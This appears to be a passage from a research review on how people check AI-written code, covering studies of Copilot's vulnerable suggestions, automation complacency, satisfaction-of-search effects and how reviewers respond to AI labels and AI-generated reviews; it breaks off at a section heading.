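Concern about the security of AI-written code began with an audit of GitHub Copilot, one of the first coding assistants, which suggested a few lines at a time. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave Copilot tasks in which a security mistake was likely and found that about 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable. A replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), found that the share of vulnerable suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

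Together with the newer 76%, these rates show that the problem has persisted across several generations of models. They don't show that AI-written code has become less secure, because today's benchmarks require far more code and cover different weaknesses.

An audit of suggestions leaves out the person who can reject or edit them. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, while 14 others worked without one. Most were students. The shares who wrote secure solutions were:

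| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People who used the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. But the groups were small, and after adjustment for experience and security training, the difference across all the tasks narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). This is suggestive evidence that a 2022 assistant caused harm, but it is weaker than the experiment's frequent citation might imply.

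On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident than people without it that their answers were secure. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote secure answers trusted it less than people who wrote insecure ones. On the file task, the average trust rating was 1.5 among those with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure answers. These comparisons rest on very few people, because only four assisted participants solved the file task securely and only one did so on the signing task.

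Perry and colleagues also measured how much each answer differed from the closest AI output. People had made significant edits to 87% of the secure answers. Editing may have led people to notice security problems, or people who understood security may have edited more. The amount of editing varied widely among insecure answers, so editing alone did not guarantee security.

One participant did almost exactly what this report asks about. The assistant produced insecure message-signing code that lacked an import statement, the line that loads a library. The participant used the error messages to identify the missing import, added it, and wrote tests. When the tests passed, they submitted the code with the security fault still in it. Nobody knows whether they would have noticed the fault if the import had been there from the start, so this example can't show whether fixing the import made them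 trust the rest of the code.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half of the students had a Codex assistant. Scanners produced too many false alarms and missed too many bugs, so three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from.

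The researchers concluded that the assisted group's rate of severe security bugs was at most 10% higher than the other group's. They chose this limit themselves, borrowing it from medical trials, and note that other organisations might want a stricter one. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* describes the result as 10% more bugs, but 10% is an upper limit. Among the assisted students, 63% of the bugs came from code they wrote themselves and 36% from suggestions they accepted.

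The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both groups of students found managing memory in C difficult, which left the assistant less room to make their code worse. The only task on which Perry's participants did no worse with an assistant was also in C. Neither experiment compared people who had repaired a suggestion with people who had received the same suggestion in working form.

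### Which security faults reviewers miss

Some latent faults are much harder to find by reading than others. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 Chromium OS code reviews that caught a security fault with 374 that missed one.

Their results can be set beside those of the Last Secure Code Benchmark, although the categories match only roughly and some of the benchmark's contain just a few scenarios:

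| Kind of fault | Working AI code with the fault | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing information | 99% | 15 | 35 |
| Failing to check input | 82% | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 80% | 8 | 58 |
| Arithmetic errors | 63% | 65 | 17 |
| Going outside a block of memory | 62% | 42 | 16 |
| Using memory after releasing it | 20% | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers did well when a few lines revealed the fault. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous. They did badly when they had to understand more of the program or imagine unusual input. The top three rows are the most worrying for reviewers of AI-written code, because agents often leave these faults in and reviewers often miss them. In the last row, agents usually avoided a fault that reviewers nearly always missed.

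The counts aren't miss rates, because the researchers found successful reviews by searching comments for words such as "overflow" and "permission", but found failed ones through security bugs that someone later discovered and fixed. The counts leave out faults that nobody has found, and the keyword search may have favoured faults that reviewers describe in standard terms. These problems could shift the proportions, but they would have to be severe to produce a contrast as large as 8 to 58 against 65 to 17.

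Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a fault when the change was spread over many directories or when they had done many reviews before. Reviewers caught slightly more faults in longer reviews.

The odds that reviewers caught a security fault in a change were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix. Where they would otherwise catch half the faults, they would catch 82% in bug fixes. This suggests that people read repairs with extra care. But the faults were in the changes under review, not in code that the fix left alone, and the reviewers were checking other people's work.

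## Automation complacency in people who check AI-written code

The Chromium OS reviewers in the last section were reading code by other people. Someone who checks a machine's work may also miss faults because people tend to check a system too little when it usually works. Psychologists studied this tendency in the operators of automated equipment long before AI wrote software. It could explain why developers overlook latent faults in AI-written code, but the classic experiment on the subject suggests that a crash should make them more watchful.

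### Complacency, bias and justified reliance

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and concluded that it arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

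Automation bias appears in people's decisions as errors of commission, when someone follows a system's wrong advice, or errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the system did not report it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

The developer of the invoice function could make either error. If the AI system proposes a new date line that turns an American 01/02/2026 into 1 February, and the developer accepts it without looking at the data, that is an error of commission. Overlooking the missing ownership check because every test passed is an error of omission, where the automated system is the set of tests.

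Neither error proves that the developer was complacent. In an earlier example, a latent fault would add ten hours of work later, and a careful 20-minute reading would find 46% of such faults. If there is a 33% chance that the code contains one, the reading saves an hour and a half on average, so a developer who skips it is complacent. If strong tests have cut the chance to 5%, the reading saves only 14 minutes on average, so skipping it is justified reliance, even if the code later turns out to be faulty.

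A developer who reads carefully will still miss 54% of the faults in this example, so researchers can't diagnose complacency from missed faults alone. They also have to measure how much people checked and compare that with how much checking the situation called for.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

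The researchers controlled the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. It stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When people had nothing to do except monitor the systems, the difference disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently.

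This suggests that people can become complacent even when a system is often wrong. Some of the participants with constant reliability had an automated routine that performed poorly throughout. A steady error rate, even a high one, may let people settle into a habit, while a changing one keeps them checking.

Findings from cockpit simulators may not apply to code review, because the tasks differ considerably. A simulator malfunction appears at a particular moment, and a participant who is looking elsewhere may miss it, whereas a reviewer can go back to the code. But the participant can see the malfunction by looking at the right display, while a reviewer can look straight at the invoice function without noticing that two lines are missing.

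### What a crash should do to a developer's attention

A crash is a visible drop in reliability, so a developer who has just watched AI-written code fail is in a similar position to the participants whose automation varied in reliability, who stayed watchful. In the three-condition experiment from the first section, the reviewers who repaired the date line should therefore find the missing ownership check more often than those whose function worked from the start, whereas the claim about repairs implies that they would find it less often.

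The effect might not last. Participants whose automation varied in reliability stayed watchful, but its reliability changed at least every ten minutes, so their results don't show how long a single failure would keep people watchful. The other participants became noticeably complacent after about 20 minutes. If a crash works like a fresh start, a developer might have roughly that long before attention slackens, which would be plenty of time to read a 13-line function but not a change of several thousand lines.

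The claim could still be true without contradicting the simulator results. For example, developers may be so used to crashes that they learn nothing from another one. If nearly every AI draft needs one small fix, the pattern of crash, repair and success is itself constant, and the developer's experience would resemble that of the participants whose routine was consistently unreliable. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers five other drafts before the invoice function. A crash in the invoice function should sharpen their attention only a little if all five earlier drafts had crashed, but a lot if all five had worked.

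The repair itself may also take attention away from the rest of the code. Fixing the date line is a manual task that competes with checking the other lines, and complacency appeared when people had a competing manual task. This would matter most for a developer who glances over the other lines during the repair and then counts them as reviewed. A developer who finishes the repair and then sets aside time just for reading is more like the people who only had to monitor, who showed no complacency.

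Finally, a crash may make a developer suspicious of the wrong thing. A failure in the date line is a good reason to look for other date errors, but it doesn't indicate that the function fails to check who owns the invoice. The developer could spend all their extra attention testing more date formats.

### Programmers who take suggestions on trust

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI partner with a human one to see whether programmers become complacent about AI systems. Nineteen computer science students at Saarland University had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI. The other seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot and spoke their thoughts aloud.

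The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each of which began when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. In some, the person showed that they had understood, for example by explaining the point in their own words. In others, the person accepted a contribution without fully understanding it, which the researchers called "trust". Their example is the remark "If Copilot says so, it'll be right."

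Copilot users' exchanges ended in trust more than twice as often as the pairs' exchanges did. Many Copilot users accepted suggestions with minimal scrutiny and assumed the code would work. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, the professor who led the team, attributes this to "a certain degree of complacency".

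The Copilot users probably didn't take many more things on trust in total than the pairs did. They took things on trust in about twice the share of episodes, but they averaged only 18 episodes per session, compared with 35 for the pairs. The Copilot sessions lacked other kinds of exchange, such as quick questions that a partner could answer at once. The version of Copilot in the study offered suggestions as people typed, and asking it a question was awkward.

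The measure also depends on what people said aloud. A student who understands a suggestion has to explain it if a human partner asks, but has less reason to explain it when working alone. Some students who accepted suggestions silently may therefore have understood them. The difference in trust endings was statistically significant, but the test compared episodes rather than people. Seven people produced all 126 Copilot episodes, so one or two unusually trusting students could have had a large influence on the result.

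The Copilot group also reported more experience with the tool, averaging 4.43 out of 10 compared with 1.33 among the pairs. They may have been ready to accept Copilot's suggestions partly because they had seen similar ones work.

Judging whether this behaviour was complacency also requires knowing how often the suggestions were wrong, but the researchers analysed conversations rather than faults in the finished code. Accepting a suggestion sometimes prevented a fault, as when Copilot reminded some students to add a missing database commit, the command that saves a change permanently. Without it, a program can appear to work but lose the data when it restarts.

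The study is modest evidence that programmers question an AI assistant less than they question a colleague. It doesn't show whether they question the assistant less after fixing one of its mistakes.

### Telling reviewers that an AI system wrote the code

Several experiments have tested whether telling people that an AI system wrote something makes them check it less, and none found that it did. It should have if people were generally complacent about AI-written code.

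Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 participants to check and repair code from Copilot, and told only half of them where it came from. The researchers recorded eye movements and actions in the code editor. The participants who knew the source searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. They also did better at the task, but had a higher mental workload. Those who hadn't been told often couldn't tell that the code was machine-written.

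Of the experiments with programmers described here, this one comes closest to the situation of a developer who has just fixed a crash, because everyone in it repaired faulty AI-written code. But it can't show the effect of repairing, because no group received the same code in working order. It only compared two groups of repairers who knew different things.

The false label in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues made the 32 practitioners look at human-written code for longer but not in finer detail. The 60% increase on the 25-line passage was only about 15 seconds on top of roughly 25, or from about one second per line to 1.6. The label made almost no difference on passages that people could read in under 20 seconds.

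Some of the extra attention went to whether the code matched its instructions. Each label displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Seven treated it as documentation, five as a requirement to check the code against, and two as both. Checking code against its prompt is a good way to find a feature that the AI system got wrong, but it is unlikely to reveal a missing permission check if the prompt never mentioned permissions.

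Twelve participants said they applied different criteria to the labelled code, depending on what they expected of AI. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Trust may therefore affect which faults reviewers can find even when it doesn't affect how long they look at the code.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but did not count how many people found them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. It is therefore unknown whether the extra time helped. It may have helped, because in an earlier study they cite, reviewers who looked longer at faulty code also tended to find more bugs. Their conclusion that reviews became longer but no more thorough is based on the length of eye movements, and someone who rereads the same lines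 at the same level of detail could still notice something new.

They also cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled machine-generated. This is worrying because tests are written for faults that somebody has already thought of, so a reviewer who checks them instead of the code may miss latent faults.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured the decisions of 385 people. Each reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, a small edit written in answer to a reviewer's comment. Platforms such as GitHub let people accept these edits with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label attributed the revision to a human or an AI system, and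 whether the revision was correct.

The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions. But people accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex, whichever label they saw.

The experiment found no label effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. Assuming that half the people in one group accepted an incorrect revision, the formula in the first section shows that an experiment of this size could reliably detect a change of about 14 percentage points if everyone judged an incorrect revision, or about 20 points if only half did. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes some evidence for a smaller effect, from an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. That machine was an automated repair tool from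 before the era of large language models.

The complexity effect looks like automation complacency, since complex code leaves people with less attention to spare, but complex code is also harder to judge even with full attention. Comparing how often people reject correct revisions and accept incorrect ones would help separate these explanations. Both mistakes should rise if people were guessing more, but only wrong acceptances should rise if they were relying on the suggestion.

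The experiment closely resembles a repair in one respect, because the revision responded to a problem a reviewer had raised. It shows that people sometimes approve a faulty fix, and do so more often in complicated code, but it doesn't measure how well they read the lines around the fix.

These experiments offer little evidence that people relax because they know AI wrote the code. They may also overstate how much a label would help in practice, since labels are most noticeable when they are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running such agents, warns that labels may lose their effect when nearly every change in a project has one. That would fit the flight simulator results, in which people stayed alert to a condition that changed but not to one that stayed the same.

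### What reviewers say about trust and checking

Reviewers themselves mostly report being stricter with AI. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each of them matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They found that 64.9% had less initial trust in the AI-written ones and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them. Some of the other answers differed just as clearly:

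| Answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also put more weight on inspecting the tests, checking how the change fits the project, and running it on their own machines. When the logic was complicated, they were more likely to rewrite part of it themselves as a check.

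The first row describes a demanding standard, but its value depends on which cases the reviewer chooses. Someone who reasons through an old date, a missing invoice and an empty database has covered three critical cases of the invoice function. They will find the fault only if they also consider a logged-in customer who requests someone else's invoice. In the second row, more than half of the respondents did not choose to block an AI-written change they were still uncertain about.

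The same team's *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) covers how reviewers decide whether a change deserves their time. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but said they wanted a change to be limited in scope, to come with reasons that fit the project and to have a person responsible for it afterwards. They also wanted evidence beyond continuous integration, the automated checks that run on each proposed change. This paper also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so it is probably a second analysis of the same survey and not independent confirmation.

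In a survey by Latif and colleagues, nearly all respondents had accepted code with a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Someone who can't explain how a piece of code works would find it hard to notice that it lacks a permission check.

The researchers also observed and interviewed 14 developers, who said that checking the code took up much of the time saved by generating it. How well developers understood the code depended on whether they had written it themselves or whether it followed conventions their team shared, not on their seniority. If the same holds for repairs, a developer who rewrites the date line may understand that line well but hardly understand the rest of the function.

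### How distrust and shallow checking coexist

It may seem odd that most reviewers say they distrust AI-written code while almost all developers admit to having accepted faulty code. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a careful developer has only a 5% chance of accepting a subtle bug in any one change. The chance of having done so at least once in n changes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which reaches 99.4% after 100 changes. A survey that asks whether something has ever happened will therefore get nearly the same answer from careful developers and careless ones, provided they have used AI for long enough.

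Respondents who require more evidence for AI-written code than for a colleague's may still require little, because they may barely check a colleague's code. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 1.6 seconds per line was a large increase over the time spent on unlabelled code, but it was still a quick look at a passage complex enough to hide a fault.

Distrust makes people want to be careful, but it doesn't help them know what to look for. Khojah and colleagues argue that company policies have the same weakness, because they call for careful checking of AI-written code without specifying what this involves, so each reviewer improvises. One software engineer with eight years of experience described glancing at labelled code for anything absurd, "or else, I would depend on the test cases". This engineer checks the code out of distrust but would still miss the ownership check. In the experiment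 by Braz and colleagues, by contrast, asking reviewers to look for security problems greatly increased the number who found them.

Repairing a bug might also make a distrustful developer less wary of the rest of the code. More than half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change. A developer who has traced the date crash to its cause, fixed it and tested both formats has done this kind of reasoning, and may feel that the code has now had the extra scrutiny it needed, even though all of that work concerned one line. If so, the developers who distrust AI most at the outset could be as much at risk as those who trust it. No experiment described here has tested this, but a researcher could ask reviewers just after the repair how thoroughly they have checked the whole function, and compare their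 answers with recordings of where they looked.

Surveys alone can't settle these questions, because people are bad at judging their own attention. Most participants in Khojah and colleagues' experiment said the label had not changed how they reviewed, but even they tended to look briefly at the labelled passages or the prompt. Similarly, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant mostly wrote less secure answers but were more confident in them.

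The wording of a survey can widen the gap. Someone who answers the same question twice, first about human colleagues and then about AI, can tell that the researchers are interested in the difference. Professional reviewers also know they are supposed to be careful with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues caution that their questions are not validated measures of trust.

People asked about the bugs they have accepted can also report only the ones that have come to light. Even an honest developer won't mention that their website exposes every customer's invoices if they haven't yet heard about it. Latif and colleagues found a link between careful reading and fewer accepted bugs, but the true benefit of careful reading could be greater than their survey suggests if careless readers have more undiscovered bugs in their code. It could also be smaller if people who like to think of themselves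 as careful forget their mistakes more easily.

Rahman and colleagues asked how reviewers treat AI-written changes in general, and Latif and colleagues asked developers about their work with AI as a whole. Neither group asked specifically about reviewing after a repair, which is the moment that matters most here. A developer could answer both groups truthfully, start every review with suspicion, and still stop reading once the crash is fixed and the tests pass.

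## Why people miss further faults after finding one

Finding one abnormality in an X-ray makes a radiologist more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists have known this since the 1960s and call it "satisfaction of search" because they first assumed that readers were satisfied with the first find and stopped looking. Psychologists prefer the term "subsequent search miss" because it doesn't presuppose the cause. A developer who fixes a crash and then overlooks a missing permission check may be making the same kind of mistake. Unlike complacency, it would not depend on a machine having written the code.

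### Measuring the effect

People might miss a second target simply because it is hard to see, so researchers compare how often people find the same target with and without another one in the picture. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes a radiology study in which Berbaum and colleagues added an artificial nodule, a small round spot, to copies of chest X-rays that contained a real abnormality. The copies were otherwise identical to the originals, so if radiologists found the real abnormality less often in the copies, the nodule had to be responsible.

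Psychologists use simpler pictures, such as a screen of L shapes with one or two Ts among them. When there are two Ts, one is darker and easier to spot. Psychologists usually compare how often people find the pale T when it is the only T with how often they find it after finding the dark one.

This comparison exaggerates the effect. People tend to find the easier target first, so the ones that remain are harder than average. Luck has a similar influence even when the targets are equally hard. Suppose a picture contains two targets, and a person has the same probability p of finding each, independently of the other. In the pictures where they find at least one, the chance that they find both is

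p² ÷ [1 − (1 − p)²] = p ÷ (2 − p)

If p is 50%, this comes to 33%. A researcher who compared the two figures would report a large effect that doesn't exist.

Becker and colleagues devised a correction that calculates how often people would find the second target if finding the first made no difference. Adamo and colleagues' review compared four methods on one set of data. Counting only the pictures where people found the dark T first gave an effect of 1.63 standard deviations, and the correction reduced it to 0.95, which is still large.

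### The size of the effect, and whether expertise helps

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each scene contained an easy-to-find face, a hard-to-find one, both or neither, and people had to click on every face they found. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, used computer-generated breast X-rays with up to two lesions.

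| Experiment | Searchers | Found when alone | Found when there was another target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard faces in forests | 60 members of the public | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| Hard faces in forests | 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Lesions in simulated mammograms | 34 experienced readers and 42 novices | 52.2% | 29.6% |

The forest figures cover every scene with two faces, regardless of which face people found first, so they avoid the statistical problem. They suggest that members of the public were about ten percentage points less likely to find the hard face when the scene also contained an easy one.

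The drop in the mammogram study is more than twice as large, probably in part because its last column counts only lesions that people had not found first. By the formula above, searchers with a 52.2% chance of finding each lesion would find the second one 35% of the time even without interference. The true effect could therefore be nearer 6 points than 23, although the formula is only a rough guide because some lesions were harder to find than others.

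If a repair also lowered reviewers' detection rate by about ten points, the three-condition experiment from the first section would need nearly 390 people per condition to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. Hollingworth and colleagues needed only 60 people because each searched dozens of scenes.

Some of these misses may occur because people become reluctant to report a target. In later studies of digital chest X-rays, radiologists who had an extra nodule to find reported fewer real abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms. They seem to have become more cautious about reporting anything else. A developer who has just fixed one problem might likewise want stronger evidence before raising another.

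Neither experiment suggests that expertise protects people. In the mammogram study, experienced readers and undergraduates with no medical training showed the same drop. But the experienced readers were also no better at finding single lesions, so the task may not have used their professional skills, since the images were artificial. The radiologists in the forest experiment had a larger drop than the public, but there were only 18 of them and they were searching forests rather than X-rays. Neither study tested experts on material they know well, as a senior programmer's own project would be.

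### Stopping early

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, concluded that people do not generally miss further abnormalities because they stop looking after finding one, though he accepted that this seemed to contribute in some cases. Berbaum and colleagues found in 1991 that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but still missed more of the real abnormalities when a nodule had been added. In a later experiment, they also found that radiologists' eyes rested on the real abnormality for just as long with the nodule as without it.

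Hollingworth and colleagues argue that total time can hide early stopping, because it includes the time people spend examining and reporting the first target. In their results, people who missed the hard face spent an average of 16.9 seconds on the scene, whether or not they had found an easy face in it. But those who had found one spent about four of those seconds reporting it, so they searched for only 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 for people who had found nothing.

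An experiment by Berbaum and colleagues fits this account. It used chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices. Adding a nodule made readers spend 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total time hardly changed.

People who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to show a smaller drop in detecting hard ones. The correlation was −0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people, although measurement noise would have weakened it. This is good evidence that people stopped early in this task and reasonable evidence that stopping early caused some of the misses.

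The members of the public may have had a good reason to stop searching after finding an easy face. Each of them saw 36 scenes with an easy face, 12 of which also had a hard one, and 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 of which had a hard one. So the chance of a hard face was 33% after finding an easy one and 50% after correctly ruling one out. The instructions did not give these proportions, but people could have sensed them. In another experiment, described in Adamo and colleagues' review, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

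One defect in a piece of code may be a sign of others. In the mathematical library that Hopkins and Hatton studied, a component with one known defect was slightly more likely than average to have another. If the same is true of other code, a developer who assumes a crash is a function's only fault would be relaxing when there is slightly more reason to keep looking.

Wolfe suggests that the habit may come from foraging. Someone picking blueberries gets the most berries by leaving a bush when its yield falls below the average for the field, even though some berries remain. A developer with ten pull requests waiting might likewise move on from one when its easy faults run out. The developer may find the most faults in an afternoon this way, but not necessarily the most serious ones.

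### Looking for more of the same

Another explanation is that people keep searching but look for things that resemble their first find. The best evidence comes from a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 possible targets. Searchers missed fewer second targets when these matched the first in colour or belonged to the same category, such as guns and ammunition. They missed fewest when the two were identical.

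But they still missed some identical targets, so searching for similar things cannot fully explain the misses. The effect also appeared in an earlier experiment with letters when both Ts were pale.

Experience may change how finding one fault affects the search for the next. In Adamo and colleagues' mammogram study, novices found 36.7% of second lesions that were the same kind as the first and 18.9% of those that were different. Experienced readers found just under 30% of each kind. Yet both groups were faster at finding a lesion of the same kind, which suggests that the first find still influenced how experienced readers searched. The matching lesions were exact copies, so the effect may be weaker for faults that are only similar.

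Wolfe and colleagues showed how easily people searching for one thing can miss another. They inserted a picture of a gorilla into chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules. Only four reported the gorilla, which was large and black, while the nodules were small, round and white. The experiment didn't test whether finding a nodule made radiologists more likely to miss the gorilla, because nobody compared scans with and without nodules.

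### Attention and memory taken up by the first find

Early stopping cannot explain why people miss targets they have looked at, so something must be stopping them from recognising those targets. Samuel and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes and found that the radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In searches for letters, people had looked directly at around half of the targets they missed.

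People may miss a second target because the first still occupies their attention and working memory, the small store of information they keep in mind during a task. Cain and Mitroff tested this by making the first target disappear as soon as someone found it. People then missed fewer second targets than when the first stayed on the screen. In a follow-up, researchers ended the search once someone found the first target, and later showed the same picture without that target. People found the remaining target as often as they found single targets in other pictures.

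Other experiments also point to limited attention. Clutter around a target didn't affect people who were looking for only one, but it made a second target harder to find. People were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within about half a second of the first.

Removing the first target frees up memory, but it also removes something that might draw the eye back and that resembles the next target. The results therefore fit more than one explanation of how the first target affected the search. Adamo and colleagues note in their review that the theory doesn't specify why a target should keep using up attention after someone has found it.

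The review proposes that people keep the first target in memory as a picture of what to look for. This would guide them towards similar targets and leave less capacity for recognising different ones. As the picture fades, they would get better at finding other things, which could explain why people who keep searching miss less. The proposal is largely untested, and Hollingworth and colleagues argue that it gives early stopping too small a role.

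*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with a larger working memory were better at finding faults that involve several parts of the code. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other faults. The missing ownership check is partly of the first kind, because a reviewer has to connect the database lookup, the login rule and the company's policy on who may see an invoice.

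### What a repair should do

These explanations lead to different expectations about the developer who has just fixed the date line:

| Explanation | What the developer does next | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Reads the other lines briefly or not at all | Reviewers who made the repair miss more faults when they can leave early, but not when they must keep reading for ten minutes |
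| Looking for more of the same | Keeps reading, but mainly for date errors | They find a second date fault more often and the missing ownership check less often, however long they read |
| Occupied attention and memory | Reads the other lines with the crash still in mind | They find more faults if they repair the date line before reading the rest than if they repair it afterwards |

The last row suggests that fixing the first fault could help reviewers find others. A developer who writes down the date fault and keeps reading is like someone searching with the first T still on the screen. They have to remember the fault, and they see it again whenever they look at the function. Once they fix it, it is no longer in the code and they may stop thinking about it.

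The three-condition experiment would not detect this, because everyone who fixes the date fault does so before reading the rest. It would need a fourth group that finds the date fault but may not fix it until they have finished reviewing. If this group misses the ownership check more often than people who fix the date fault first, then completing the repair has helped.

Even then, fixing the crash might only make the developer as likely to find another fault as someone who never saw a crash. In the follow-up to Cain and Mitroff's experiment, removing the first target raised detection of the second only to the rate for single targets.

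A repair also takes far more thought than clicking on a letter. The developer has to work out which formats the database contains, write new code and decide whether it is right. They may still be wondering about a third format long after the tests pass. The repair removes the crash, but the new line is longer than the one it replaced and still needs checking.

### When reviewers begin with someone else's findings

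No experiment has tested these predictions on repaired code, but two have measured what else reviewers found when given a list of known faults.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes. Each change contained two faults of the same kind and one of a different kind. Half of the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two matching faults. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other matching fault but make them more likely to miss the different one.

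In the first change, the comment was about a value that might be missing, which would crash the program. Reviewers often ignore this risk because they assume that another part of the program has already checked for it. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second fault of this kind, compared with two of the 17 who didn't see it. The comment evidently reminded them of a risk they would otherwise not have considered. In the second change, the comment was about a fault that reviewers usually look for anyway, and it made no detectable difference.

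Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments do not make reviewers miss other kinds of fault, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the reminder effect. In the first change, 14 of the 21 people who saw the comment found the different fault (67%), compared with 14 of the 17 who did not see it (82%). That drop is larger than the one in the forest experiment, but with so few people it could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a large drop in the odds of finding the fault to a doubling of them.

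In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from wrong calculations to duplicated code, in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers did a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit or add to. For the rest, they started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

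The GPT-4 reviews named 42% of the planted problems on average. Yet the developers who received them finished with a median of 50%, the same as those who started without a review. If they had also found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%.

That calculation assumes that the problems GPT-4 missed were as easy for people to find as the ones it caught. If GPT-4 mostly caught problems that developers would have noticed anyway, its review would add little to their total even if they read the rest of the code as well as they would have without it. The equal scores therefore don't prove that the review distracted anyone.

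The locations of the comments are better evidence. In the reviews that began with GPT-4's comments, developers commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 in the manual reviews. They mostly stayed near the lines GPT-4 had flagged. They also found fewer problems themselves, about 4.7 per review compared with 7.7, though some of the difference must be problems GPT-4 had already listed.

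Individual developers did not comment on significantly fewer lines when they had a GPT-4 review. As a group, they commented on fewer distinct lines because different people commented on the same places. This overlap matters more to a team than to a single reviewer, since a second reader is most useful when they look where the first did not. The developers may also have read other lines without finding anything to criticise.

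Stopping the search early probably doesn't explain the missed faults. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments averaged 56 minutes, compared with 42 for manual reviews, although the difference was not statistically significant. The developers must have spent some of the extra time reading and checking the comments, which could hide a shorter search elsewhere, as in the X-ray experiments. They were no more confident in their reviews when they had help, so they don't seem to have thought that GPT-4's comments completed the review.

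The two experiments may have had different results because reviewers received different amounts of feedback. A single comment about a neglected risk can give a reviewer something new to check throughout the program. The GPT-4 reviews listed nine problems on average, and a reviewer can spend most of a session working through such a list. Tufano and colleagues caution that their study may have been too small to give reliable answers. Today's models would also probably name more of the planted problems than GPT-4 did.

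### Faults in the last file

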